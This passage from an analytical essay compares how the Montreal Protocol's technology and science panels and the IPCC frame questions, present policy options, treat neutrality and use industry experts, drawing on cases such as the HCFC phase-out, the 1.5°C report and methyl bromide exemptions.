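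People at the meeting did not always use the figures carefully. The Bulletin cites estimates that the phase-out could avoid the equivalent of 18 to 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The lower figure closely matches TEAP's scenario 2 estimate for the phase-out alone, and the higher one closely matches its scenario 2 estimate with all the other measures added. The parties had adopted neither version. TEAP's scenario 1 estimate for refrigeration, which accounted for most of the climate benefit, was about 13 billion tonnes.

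Before they left Montreal, the parties requested a study, at Kuwait's suggestion, of HCFC substitutes in hot climates and other difficult conditions such as deep mines, as UNEP's *Decision XIX/8* and the Bulletin record. They also promised to review the servicing allowances and the need for exemptions later, and UNEP records that their further adjustment in 2018 followed from those promises.

### Questions that were too narrow

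The answer to a decision request covers only the question asked. The 2006 request did not mention cost, and TEAP did not estimate costs, although it called cost-effectiveness a vital part of the choice. But money was one of the main subjects in Montreal. Brazil and Argentina wanted a legal link between the new limits and the funding, and Japan supported maintaining the Multilateral Fund but not enlarging it. The parties promised "stable and sufficient" funding before they had an estimate of the cost. At the same meeting, they asked TEAP to work out how much the fund would need for 2009 to 2011, taking the new HCFC limits into account.

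Reaching the 2006 question had also taken three attempts. In 2002 the parties to both the ozone and climate treaties asked for the special report on ozone and climate that the IPCC and TEAP published in 2005. The original terms of reference did not cover the continuing use of ozone-depleting chemicals. It soon became clear that the report could not leave this out, but it described only the effects on the climate. The parties to the Montreal Protocol then had to ask for a supplement on the effects on ozone.

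After the supplement, the parties organised a workshop in July 2006 to list practical measures, and told governments that every measure must "arise from the report". The report had not always dealt explicitly with some of the most obvious measures, such as an earlier end to HCFCs, but the organisers found enough cross-references to include them. The parties had also ruled out ranking the measures, and nobody had considered when the savings would occur, so the workshop produced a single list that was of little use for choosing between measures.

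Narrow questions are quicker to answer. TEAP could answer the 2006 request within a year because it concerned one group of chemicals. The parties meet every year, so they can correct a badly framed question much sooner than the IPCC's members can. But frequent requests take up the time of experts whom the parties do not pay. In 2007 TEAP failed to finish a study of carbon tetrachloride, and Switzerland withdrew a proposal to help pay for the methyl bromide committee's meetings after the United States opposed it.

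Sometimes the parties cannot agree to pursue a subject. In 2007 the European Union proposed decisions on new ozone-depleting substances that last only a short time in the atmosphere. The United States said the substances posed no significant threat, and the European Union dropped the idea by the end of the week. The parties still took up the subject through the regular review, by including short-lived substances in the science panel's terms of reference for 2010.

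### How the IPCC gets its questions

The IPCC's member governments begin each assessment cycle by discussing what they want from it. Before the seventh assessment, 66 of the 195 sent in their views, according to The Hindu's *IPCC work on seventh climate assessment threatened by shorter timelines*. One recommendation was to make sure the IPCC contributed to the 2028 global stocktake, the review of collective progress that governments carry out every five years under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change.

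In January 2024, in Istanbul, the governments agreed on the set of reports. That December, the bureau and a group of selected scientists met in Kuala Lumpur to draft outlines, a stage called scoping. The outlines then went to a plenary in Hangzhou in February 2025, as Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report* describes, and the governments approved those for the three working groups there. The IPCC chooses authors only after that, and they write several drafts for review by experts and governments.

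This procedure gives governments a say in the questions but makes the questions broad. An outline has to satisfy 195 governments with different problems, and the authors then have to cover the literature on every part of it. *Issues in Science and Technology* criticises Working Group III's chapters for dealing with broad issues in reducing emissions, whereas each TEAP committee keeps to one kind of use. The article was written in the early years of IPCC assessments, but the procedure it describes is largely unchanged.

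Governments also cannot easily change the question once the work is under way. The IPCC sets a cut-off date for each report, and new research after that date has to wait for a later assessment, as its chair, Jim Skea, explained in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*. A government with an urgent question is therefore likely to need a special report.

### The report on 1.5°C

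The IPCC's best-known special report began with a request from the climate convention. In Paris in December 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had fought for the lower figure, but scientists had studied it much less than 2°C. The conference therefore invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emission cuts needed to stay within it. The IPCC accepted in April 2016, and governments approved the summary in October 2018, in time for that December's climate conference.

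The report answered the question directly. Human activity had already warmed the world by about 1°C, and at the current rate warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. To stay near that limit, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The world would lose 70 to 90 percent of its coral reefs at 1.5°C and more than 99 percent at 2°C.

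At the December conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to take note of it. The conference works by consensus, so the four could block the wording, and the science session ended without a conclusion on the report. In their final decision, governments welcomed its "timely completion" and invited countries to make use of it.

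The report was requested and on time, so neither poor timing nor an irrelevant question explains the dispute. A conference of nearly 200 governments had invited the report, but some of them did not want its findings to carry weight. Civillini (2024), in *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk*, notes that Saudi Arabia and some other countries rich in fossil fuels have opposed strong recognition of IPCC reports in the climate negotiations.

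The conference also had no limit to tighten, because under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target. Even if the conference had welcomed the report, no country's obligations would have changed. The report had more effect where a government could act on its own. That October, the British government asked its official climate advisers to reconsider the country's long-term target, and in June 2019 Parliament changed the 2050 target from an 80 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions to net zero.

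### The dispute over the Seventh Assessment

The last assessment shows why many governments want the IPCC's next main reports before the 2028 stocktake. Its final report came out in March 2023 and featured prominently in the first stocktake that December, when governments agreed for the first time to start "transitioning away from fossil fuels", according to Civillini. If the next reports appear in 2029, they will miss the second stocktake by a year and be about four years old at the third.

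The climate convention has formally asked the IPCC to align its work with the stocktake. Most governments belong to both bodies, but a request from one does not bind the other, and the IPCC decides by consensus. In Istanbul in 2024 its members agreed only that the working group reports would come out in 2028 or 2029 and the synthesis report by late 2029. They have still not settled the dates. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that the plenary in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026 was the sixth failure in a row.

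Supporters of a longer timetable have serious arguments. Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, said in Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very fast process would not be inclusive. Scientists in poorer countries may struggle to get time off work for unpaid IPCC duties or to publish their research before the cut-off. Aditi Mukherji, an IPCC author, argued in Hindustan Times' *Even in the debate over the timeline of climate reports* that researchers know far less about adapting to climate change than about reducing emissions, and would benefit from more time to study it. She expected the next report on physical science to contain few new insights.

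Those pressing for 2028 suspect other motives. In a letter, ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island nations criticised governments "whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases", according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). The least developed countries, whose scientists have some of the fewest resources, also want the earlier date, which weakens the claim that speed mainly harms the poor. In Addis Ababa, Zambia argued that the IPCC could meet the 2028 date without shutting out developing countries if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave their experts more support.

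Of the three attributes, one side is mainly defending salience and the other legitimacy, and both appeal to credibility. A report that arrives after the stocktake will be less relevant to it, but one that large countries consider rushed and unfair may face the same objections as the report on 1.5°C.

The gap has narrowed in one respect. In Addis Ababa, Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and five other countries asked for the reports on impacts and on reducing emissions to be published in 2029, so the physical science report may be easier to schedule. But the session ran over time, some small delegations had to go home, and Skea suspended it without a decision. The governments resumed online in December and agreed the budget, but put off the dates again. They will next try to set them in Singapore, about twenty months before the climate conference that concludes the stocktake.

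## How options are put to governments

An ozone panel can tell the parties how many years sooner the ozone layer would recover if they ended one use of one chemical. The IPCC more often estimates how far the whole world could cut emissions by building solar power or protecting forests. Neither tells governments which option to choose. The ozone panels' options are narrower, and many concern a limit or exemption that the parties wrote into the treaty and can vote to change.

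### Turning controls into curves

Ozone-depleting chemicals differ in how much chlorine or bromine they carry, how long they last and how readily sunlight breaks them up. The science panel combines them into one number, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC). Scientists start with each gas's concentration near the ground a few years earlier, because air takes that long to reach the stratosphere. They multiply it by the number of chlorine atoms per molecule and by the fraction of molecules that have broken up. They do the same for bromine, multiply the result by about 60 because a bromine atom destroys about 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom, and add the two totals.

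Ozone levels would be a poor guide to what a control achieves. According to the executive summary of the 2022 assessment, September ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level in about 2066, but the models give dates from 2049 to 2077. In models with high greenhouse gas emissions, it returns about 15 years earlier than in the central case. A control that brought recovery forward by two or three years would be hard to detect against differences of that size. EESC depends almost entirely on emissions of the chemicals themselves, so it isolates the effect of the control.

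To compare options, the scientists project future EESC, assuming every country obeys the existing rules. They then remove one source of emissions, recalculate, and note how much earlier EESC returns to its 1980 level. Some of their tables instead give the reduction in total excess EESC before that return. This second measure also includes the benefit of a control that lowers EESC for decades without changing the return date much.

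The parties had a table of this kind when they sped up the HCFC phase-out in 2007. In its 2006 assessment, the science panel estimated that ending all HCFC emissions at once would reduce the total excess by about 16 percent, the most for any group of chemicals. About 12 points of this came from future production and 4 from HCFCs already in equipment and foams. Ending CFC emissions would have cut the excess by about 11 percent, nearly all of it from existing equipment and foams. The treaty limits production and consumption but does not regulate leaks from old refrigerators, so cutting HCFC production was the largest remaining gain the parties could get by changing a limit.

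### The options in the 2022 assessment

The 2022 assessment is the latest the science panel has published in full. The parties had asked for "possible future policy scenarios" in the terms of reference, and the summary has a section on policy considerations. Four of the options there show how much the panel can offer in different circumstances.

| Option | Position under the treaty | Estimated effect |
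|---|---|---|
| End emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks | Exempt from the limits | EESC in middle latitudes returns to its 1980 level almost 4 years sooner |
| End emissions of methyl bromide from quarantine and pre-shipment treatment | Exempt from the limits | The same return comes 2 years sooner |
| End emissions of dichloromethane, a solvent | No limits | Quickly reverses a loss of about 1 Dobson unit of ozone |
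| Cut human emissions of nitrous oxide by 3 percent, on average, from 2023 to 2070 | No limits | Adds about 0.5 Dobson units of ozone over the same period |

A Dobson unit measures the ozone overhead, and the global average is about 300, so the last two effects are well under 1 percent.

Feedstocks are raw materials that factories turn into other chemicals. Governments left them out of the limits because they assumed that only 0.5 percent of the amount produced would escape (Reimann, Western and colleagues, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, 2026). Most of the four-year gain would come from carbon tetrachloride. The estimate uses the level of feedstock emissions that scientists calculated in 2022 and may be too low. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) covers new research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions, together with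 space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

Exporters use methyl bromide to kill pests in timber, grain and other goods before shipping. The science panel had already pointed out the two-year gain in earlier assessments, but the treaty still allowed this use in 2022. Governments have reasons to hesitate, because an invasive insect can do great damage and importing countries may refuse untreated goods. The case shows that governments can repeatedly decline a clear, quantified option even when they have full power to act on it.

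For dichloromethane and nitrous oxide, the science panel's position is more like the IPCC's. It can estimate what a cut would achieve, but the treaty sets no limits on these gases, so the parties would have to amend it first. Adding nitrous oxide would bring in farming, because much of the gas comes from fertilised soil.

The panel words all of these options conditionally, giving the result that would follow if emissions stopped. It does not judge whether anyone could stop them, so the figures are best read as the most that a control could achieve. The parties had also asked about stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by adding reflective particles to the upper atmosphere. The scientists answered that it could deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and delay recovery, and that they knew too little to evaluate it more firmly. They did not say whether governments should allow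 it.

### TEAP's form of answer

TEAP judges whether cuts are feasible, which the science panel does not do. For a given use, it typically states how large a cut industry could make and by what date. In 1991 it reported that developed countries could eliminate virtually all use of the controlled chemicals between 1995 and 1997, provided that substitutes such as HCFCs were available in commercial quantities. In Copenhagen the following year, the parties moved the end date in developed countries to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs.

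An answer in this form is close to the wording of a treaty limit, which also consists of a chemical, a percentage and a date. Delegates who accept TEAP's judgement still have to decide how close to the feasible date the limit should be, and a government that wants a much later date has to explain why. TEAP does not say which date is right. The parties can weigh its finding against money, trade or fairness to poorer countries, as they did with HCFCs in 2007.

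TEAP used scenarios again before the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs had replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses. They barely affect ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2014 the parties asked TEAP to estimate the effects of avoiding them. Its main scenarios for refrigeration and air conditioning differed in when manufacturers would start to switch. In one, all manufacturers started by 2020. In another, makers of stationary air conditioners, the largest source of future demand, waited until 2025. In a third, all manufacturers waited until 2025. Negotiators could compare the three to see how much extra HFC use each delay would cause.

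The amendment that followed gave HFCs their own schedule of limits. Compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to NOAA's summary. The parties are now phasing down HFCs while they complete the HCFC phase-out, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), so TEAP's next answers will again apply to existing limits.

TEAP makes recommendations about exemptions, but it applies tests that the parties wrote, which set out what kinds of harm justify an exemption. For most chemicals, a use counts as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no feasible substitute. For methyl bromide, the applicant must show that losing the chemical would cause a significant market disruption. The experts assess whether an applicant, such as a tomato grower or an inhaler manufacturer, meets the relevant test.

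### The IPCC's neutrality rule

The IPCC's member governments adopted principles for its work in 1998. Under these, "IPCC reports should be neutral with respect to policy", although they may need to deal objectively with the scientific, technical and socio-economic factors that bear on particular policies. The familiar phrase "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" is a shorter version of this rule.

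The rule allows authors to compare the costs of different measures, estimate the consequences of missing a target, and judge how well existing policies have worked. In its 2022 report, Working Group III found that carbon taxes and emissions trading covered more than a fifth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, but that their coverage and prices were too low to produce deep cuts. This is a fairly blunt judgment of government policy, but the group did not tell any government to introduce a carbon tax or raise an existing one.

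The IPCC may not choose the goal. The climate convention commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, and in its early years many people hoped the IPCC would say what level of warming was dangerous. In its 2001 report the IPCC said that science could inform this decision, but that it was a value judgement to be made through political processes. The report instead described how the risks to ecosystems, poor countries and the world economy grow as temperatures rise. Governments did not agree on a temperature limit in a binding treaty until 2015. The IPCC also cannot say how large a share of the effort each country should bear.

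IPCC reports describe what happens in models that meet a given goal. According to the 2022 report, in modelled pathways with a better than even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, global emissions peak before 2025 and fall by 43 percent from their 2019 level by 2030. Many news reports shortened this to say that emissions must peak by 2025. The IPCC report was describing model results, and the models mostly worked in steps of five or ten years. Its wording is more accurate, but ministers have to work out what the results imply for their own countries.

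### Working Group III's chart of options

The IPCC's closest equivalent to the ozone panels' list of options is a chart in the summary of the same 2022 report. It shows about forty ways to reduce emissions, grouped by sectors such as energy, land use, buildings, transport and industry. The length of each option's bar shows how much it could cut annual emissions in 2030, compared with a future in which governments roughly keep their existing policies. Colours divide each bar by cost, from reductions that would save money over the option's lifetime to those that would cost between 100 and 200 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided.

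Wind and solar power have two of the longest bars, at roughly 4 billion tonnes a year each, compared with world emissions of about 59 billion tonnes in 2019. Much of this wind and solar power would cost less than the electricity it replaced. Nuclear power and carbon capture at power stations come to less than 1 billion tonnes each. The authors concluded that measures costing 100 dollars a tonne or less could together cut emissions by at least half the 2019 level by 2030, and that more than half of this cut could come from measures costing less than 20 dollars a tonne.

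The chart is therefore quite specific about quantity and cost, and in one respect more useful than the science panel's table, which has no costs. It does not explicitly rank the options, but a reader can see at once which ones have long bars and low costs. It has two weaknesses that TEAP's answers usually avoid. The estimates are global, although costs vary greatly between a sunny country with cheap loans and a cloudy one with expensive loans. They also treat each option separately, so a reader cannot simply add the bars together. For example, an efficient building saves less carbon once the electricity grid is clean.

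Governments also cannot use the chart to change an existing limit, because under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target. A delegate who learns that solar power could cut emissions by 4 billion tonnes does not know how much of that cut their country would make, and governments have no meeting where they vote on it. The ozone parties could take a percentage and a date from TEAP and debate them the same week.

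The IPCC has been much more specific when governments had already agreed on a goal. Its 2018 report on 1.5°C could give percentages and dates for global emission cuts because governments had named that limit in Paris. The neutrality rule was the same as in 2001, which suggests that it explains less of the difference between the two bodies than whether governments had an agreed goal and a decision to make.

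### The argument over neutrality

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, gave the debate much of its vocabulary in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. He describes an issue advocate, who argues for one option, an honest broker, who sets out a range of options and leaves the choice to others, and a science arbiter, who answers decision makers' factual questions. Pielke thinks that arbiters work well when people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain. If a tornado is approaching a meeting, everyone in the room wants to survive, so learning its path practically settles what to do. Facts settle much less in a dispute such as abortion, where people disagree about values, and in such cases he wants experts to widen the range of options. He also warns against advocates who claim that the science alone requires their preferred policy.

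By this classification TEAP is mostly an arbiter. It acted partly as a broker when it compared several HCFC and HFC schedules, but the parties had already agreed that they wanted to end or reduce the use of these chemicals. Climate policy is closer to Pielke's abortion case, because governments disagree about who should pay and how much risk to accept. Pielke would advise the IPCC to offer more options, but a chart with forty of them already offers plenty. The chart doesn't link any one option to a government's particular problem, which is difficult to do for 195 governments at once.

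Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired Working Group III for its 2014 report, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a more ambitious role for assessors in a 2015 article, "Cartography of pathways". They argue that politicians cannot simply choose the goals and leave experts to find the means, because people often change their minds about a goal when they learn what it would take. A government might support a strict temperature limit until it finds that the cheapest route needs vast areas of farmland for energy crops. Edenhofer and Kowarsch want assessors to map several routes, including routes to different goals, with the costs and side effects of each, and politicians to choose among them.

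The 2007 HCFC negotiation supports part of this idea. TEAP's three schedules were a small map that helped the parties, even though they eventually took a route between the ones TEAP had drawn. But the IPCC's maps show how much depends on who draws them. For the 2014 report, modellers supplied 116 scenarios with a likely chance of staying below 2°C. Sabine Fuss and colleagues pointed out that year that in 101 of them, the world would eventually have to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than it emitted. Hardly anyone had tried such removal on a large scale. The models tended to include it because they were designed to find the cheapest route over a whole century, and a cost in 2080 counts for little in that calculation. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the IPCC, argue that these pathways helped to make large-scale removal seem a normal part of climate policy before governments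 had debated it.

The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown went further in 2017, arguing that the IPCC cannot be both relevant to policy and fully neutral about it. Authors cannot map every possible route, so they have to decide which are worth mapping. They also make hundreds of smaller technical choices in which an error would hurt some people more than others, and they cannot refer all of these back to governments. In the options chart, for example, the authors put methane and carbon dioxide on one scale by comparing their warming effects over 100 years, the usual convention. Over 20 years a tonne of methane counts for about three times as much, so the bars for plugging gas leaks and covering landfills would be much longer. A government that fears rapid warming in the next two decades might prefer the shorter period.

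The ozone panels face the same difficulty, as with household refrigerators. From 1993, German manufacturers sold models cooled by hydrocarbons, which do not harm ozone but can catch fire. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not approve hydrocarbons for new household refrigerators until 2011. Engineers in both countries knew how the appliances worked, but regulators differed over how much fire risk to accept, and an expert who calls a substitute "feasible" takes a position on questions like this.

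Havstad and Brown argue persuasively that assessments cannot be neutral in this strict sense. Assessors still have reason to avoid making recommendations, because leaving out advice is much easier than leaving out every value judgement. TEAP's experts had fewer contested values to decide because the parties had settled many of them in advance, through the phase-out goal and the tests for exemptions. IPCC authors have a temperature limit but no agreed rule for sharing the effort, which leaves more room for their own judgement and more grounds for complaint.

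The main defence of the IPCC's rule against making recommendations is political. Its members include oil exporters, small islands and large industrial countries, and all the governments taking part must agree to its summaries. In 2021 they approved a statement that humans have unequivocally warmed the planet. Saudi Arabia and Russia would surely not have accepted that text if it had also advised countries to stop producing oil. Because they did accept it, they find it harder to dispute the science in negotiations. On this view, a recommendation would gain the IPCC little, because governments that wanted to act would not need it and the others could use it as a reason to leave.

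The defence is sound within limits, but neutral wording has not always secured governments' support. Four governments refused to welcome the 1.5°C report in 2018, although it prescribed nothing. In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from the IPCC and dozens of other international organisations that it called contrary to its interests. Leaving out advice will not satisfy a government that objects to the findings or to international bodies in general.

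TEAP's record also shows that experts can be specific without driving governments away. This is partly because its options usually apply to uses found in most countries, such as foam and air conditioning. An IPCC table showing in similar detail which countries could cut which emissions would single some of them out, and governments have removed country groupings from IPCC summaries for that reason. TEAP judges individual countries mainly when they apply for methyl bromide exemptions, and those applications have led to some of its sharpest disputes.

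## How assessors obtain knowledge that companies hold

TEAP could tell the parties how fast an industry could give up a chemical because many of its members worked in that industry. Assessors rarely get this kind of help. The people who know most about replacing a chemical usually work for the companies that make or use it. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone treaty, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology in 2002 that a company's best engineers are among its most valuable assets, so lending them to a public body is expensive whatever the subject. He added that no company wants to lend them to help governments regulate it.

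Companies sometimes take part, usually when an issue has become so prominent that staying away looks risky. According to Parson, most either give advice too vague to use or defend their current products by arguing that any change would be costly, difficult or just as harmful.

### The studies of the 1970s

In 1975 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the CFC and aerosol industry each published a study of the costs and benefits of controlling CFCs. The two studies reached opposite conclusions, according to TEAP's history of its own work (TEAP 2007).

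In 1979, the Rand Corporation, a research institute, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences made the most serious early attempts to find out how far the United States could cut its CFC use. Both surveyed and interviewed people in industry, and the Academy also included a few industry experts in its study. The experts disagreed widely. Rand concluded that the country could cut its use by at most 25 percent at any price, and the Academy put the maximum at 50 percent. People who wanted deeper cuts could not show that such cuts were feasible, because they lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the industry's claims.

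Ten years later, the Montreal Protocol's technology panel put the feasible cut at 95 percent or more. The comparison is a little unfair to the 1979 studies, because the United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Gareau (2010) points out in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* that the ban covered about half of the country's use, in the market where replacement cost least. The remaining uses were harder to replace, and companies had not yet had much reason to look for substitutes. Even so, the Rand and Academy researchers had to ask companies about a change the companies did not want, and had few ways to check the answers.

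### How TEAP organised its work

When the panels began in 1988, UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, let the technology panel organise itself differently from the others so that it could attract experts from industry. Its organisers gave each main type of use its own working group, which judged particular substitutes and changes in practice, such as ways to make insulating foam with less CFC.

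Most of the early members came from companies that used the chemicals. The organisers kept CFC producers out of the first assessment because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction. They admitted the producers in 1990, when, according to TEAP, these companies supported further cuts and had turned to developing substitutes. The parties never again excluded the makers of a chemical, even when some of them opposed controls on it.

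By 2007 more than 900 experts from about 65 countries had served on TEAP and its committees, about 47 percent of them from industry. Their employers or sponsors pay for their time. The parties cover only the travel of experts from developing countries and former communist economies. TEAP estimated that its reports took more than 4,000 working days a year, worth about $2.6 million including travel.

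The working groups met in private, so competitors could talk more freely about what had worked and what had failed. They also had antitrust protection, which matters because competition authorities may treat technical cooperation between rivals as collusion. The groups did not send their reports to outside reviewers, so they worked quickly and could use results too new to have appeared in a journal.

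The organisers relied on members to check each other instead of using peer review. They chose people whose expertise overlapped and whose interests conflicted. A company selling a substitute would gain from a rapid phase-out, but a manufacturer that had to re-equip its factory would suffer if it came too soon. A company selling a rival substitute had reason to point out the first substitute's faults. According to the National Research Council, the groups almost always reached agreement without a formal procedure. In a very few cases, they printed a dissenting view in the report.

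This kind of check can catch things that peer review misses. An academic reviewer can examine the evidence a company supplies, but an engineer from a competitor is more likely to know what the company has left out. The check fails if everyone with the relevant knowledge wants the same answer.

TEAP's members also helped bring about the changes they were assessing. Gary Taylor co-chaired the committee on halons and chaired fire-protection organisations that could stop the use of halons in testing and training and approve substitutes. Stephen Andersen co-chaired the committee on solvents and headed a US Defense Department committee that approved substitutes for the military. Other members returned to their industries and urged colleagues to switch. Parson found that TEAP's estimates of feasible cuts usually proved accurate or slightly too cautious. Some of that accuracy probably came from members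 carrying out their own forecasts, so it is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems.

### Why companies took part

Companies joined mainly because they needed help to obey the law. TEAP started work soon after governments had agreed to halve CFC use, when many people were already calling for tighter limits. In countries that had already given up CFC spray cans, companies had to make the cut in uses where CFCs were harder to replace. A TEAP committee brought together more expertise on a single use than even the largest company had.

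Members also learned early which uses would be easy to convert and which would be hard, and this helped their companies forecast markets and find new customers. They worked closely with the best engineers from competing companies, whom they would not normally have met, and earned their respect.

Parson concludes that TEAP's success depended on three conditions:

- The technical problems were too hard for one organisation to solve easily but narrow enough for a small group to deal with.
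- The organisers could find people who understood the same technology well but had different interests in the outcome, so that they would expose each other's biased claims.
- Members had something to gain from the work, but not so much that they spent their time manoeuvring against each other.

He also describes two ways TEAP's weaker efforts failed. When members believed they could block further controls, companies did not take the work seriously, and the reports were technically poor and easier to attack. When members thought a finding would bring large gains or losses to particular companies, they stopped sharing information.

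Parson bases these conclusions on a comparison of TEAP's better and worse efforts, which is more informative than a single success. But all of these efforts took place under one treaty, and the 2002 article does not name the weaker ones. The conditions therefore plausibly explain TEAP's record, but the comparison does not show whether they apply to other subjects such as climate change or AI.

Governments had the most influence over whether companies gained anything by sharing what they knew. Before 1987, a company that told assessors it could replace CFCs made regulation more likely. Once the treaty was in force, the cuts were coming anyway, and a company that kept quiet lost the chance to learn from others. The treaty and TEAP's method appeared within about a year of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. My guess is that the method would have achieved little in 1979, because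 companies then had good reason to think they could prevent controls altogether.

### The verdict of 2007

The National Research Council's review called TEAP "the single area of conspicuous success" in involving outside experts. It credited the mix of company, academic and government experts with making TEAP's work relevant, credible and legitimate. It also found that TEAP had repeatedly helped to improve the technology it assessed. The Council's explanation is very similar to Parson's and cites his work, so the two judgements are not fully independent.

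In its own history, TEAP quotes the Council's praise and a tribute from David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Doniger, who was on the task force that wrote the history, called TEAP's reports "the gold standard" for both industry and environmental groups. Even so, an environmental group's support for a panel with so many industry experts is notable.

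The Council also found weaknesses. By 2007 companies had solved most of the problems that mattered to them, and the remaining questions interested governments more than companies, so TEAP found it harder to recruit enough experts. TEAP's long success had also provoked people who wanted to bring it back under political control. The Council thought that leaving costs out of the technical judgements had helped TEAP get started, but that assessors of other subjects could not assume, as TEAP had, that innovation would soon make the alternatives cheap.

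### Industry and Working Group III

The IPCC allows experts who work in industry to serve as authors. Governments and other organisations nominate candidates, and the bureau selects among them for expertise. But in 2002 Parson found that very few private-sector experts took part in Working Group III, whose authors came mainly from universities, research institutes, governments and campaigning organisations.

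The IPCC's procedures give companies little reason to take part. Its chapters cover broad subjects and rely mainly on peer-reviewed literature, and authors must document their reply to every review comment. At the time of the InterAcademy Council's review, Working Group III could use some other sources, such as government reports and technical information about particular technologies, but only if reviewers could obtain them on request. A company could hardly contribute confidential test results on those terms. The same rules let any reader trace a claim to its source, which TEAP's readers often cannot do.

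Companies also had little to gain from helping climate assessors. In 2002, emitting carbon dioxide cost nothing in most of the industrialised world. Parson thought even a price of a few dollars a tonne would persuade some businesses to cooperate. Carbon prices have since spread, so the incentive is stronger now, at least in some industries.

The 2005 special report on ozone and climate, which the IPCC and TEAP published together, suggests that IPCC author teams can include people from industry. One of its coordinating lead authors was Nick Campbell of Arkema, a French producer of CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs. The report covered a narrow group of chemicals, and their makers already faced controls on many of them.

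Parson did not think the IPCC could run assessments like TEAP's, so he proposed groups outside it for manageable parts of the climate problem. His candidates included steelmaking, car fuel efficiency, household appliances and carbon capture. He left out gas turbines, industrial furnaces and solar cells, because a better design could give one manufacturer a decisive advantage, and companies would therefore not share what they knew. This is a serious limitation, because solar power later became one of the two largest options for cutting emissions in Working Group III's 2022 chart, and a panel on Parson's model would not have covered it.

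### Methyl bromide

TEAP also applied its method to the fumigant methyl bromide, under much worse conditions. In the mid-1990s the parties' experts estimated that ending its use by 2001 would reduce the total excess of chlorine in the atmosphere by 13 percent, more than any other measure they considered. TEAP's methyl bromide committee had 65 members, including people from the companies that made it.

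The companies that made methyl bromide had no substitutes to sell. Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the committee, said this left them with no business interest in alternatives. Many of the farmers who used methyl bromide also wanted to keep it, so they and the manufacturers had no reason to challenge each other's claims.

Members accused each other of bad faith. Their 1994 report stated that alternatives existed for a number of uses, but that none was ready for uses that made up somewhat under 10 percent of the amount used in 1991. Gareau calls the report vague, but manufacturers and many users attacked it, perhaps because it implied that most uses had an alternative. In 1995 most members thought that industry could halve its use by 2001. Some thought it could stop completely by then, and others thought it could cut only a few percent.

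Parson's later book, which Gareau quotes, records that the leaders of the methyl bromide committee met the kind of obstruction they had expected from CFC producers in 1989 but never experienced once those companies joined. Gareau concludes that the CFC phase-out succeeded largely because it offered producers profitable alternatives. The contrast supports him, since TEAP used similar methods in both cases. But the methyl bromide committee still reached clear conclusions with manufacturers present, reporting in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 percent of uses and that no crop needed the chemical.

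The exemptions caused more trouble because the committee now had to judge applications from individual countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency held that each government decided for itself whether it met the market disruption test, so the committee could find that a substitute worked without settling whether a country qualified for an exemption.

American strawberry growers were the main example. According to Gareau, the committee reported in 2003 that alternatives were technically and economically workable for all strawberry and tomato growing. The United States replied with site-specific and market studies that predicted losses for some growers and gains for foreign competitors. The California Strawberry Commission had helped fund work by some of the economists who produced these studies. The economist Catherine Norman estimated that growers would end up bearing only a fraction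 of the cost given in the US application.

According to *Balancing Expertise*, a chapter in a 2019 book on science advice, the committee then declined to rule on whether countries' claims that they lacked alternatives were valid, and the parties' November 2003 meeting ended without agreement on exemptions. The American delegation warned that refusing exemptions could break up the domestic coalition behind its work in international bodies. Gareau interprets this warning as a threat to leave the treaty.

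In March 2004 the parties held the treaty's first extraordinary meeting, in Montreal, with 114 governments present by IISD's count. By then they had given the committee new guidance, and it recommended approving most of the exemptions. One committee member disagreed and, according to *Balancing Expertise* (2019), set up a table outside the meeting room with vegetables, melons, pistachios and dates that farmers had grown without methyl bromide.

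The parties eventually allowed the United States almost 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, the phase-out year. The American share of all exemptions rose from almost half that year to over 90 percent in 2009. MBTOC's *Evaluation of Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide Submitted in 2024* (2024) shows that the committee was still assessing applications almost twenty years after the deadline.

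### Conflicts of interest

Asking companies to assess rules that affect them creates an obvious conflict of interest. TEAP answers that its members have a "coincidence of interest", because they share the treaty's aim of phasing out these chemicals. On this view, a conflict would arise only if a member worked against the phase-out or promoted an employer's interests. This defence is not very satisfactory, because it implies that an expert who honestly believes a phase-out is impossible has a conflict, while one who exaggerates how easy it will be does not.

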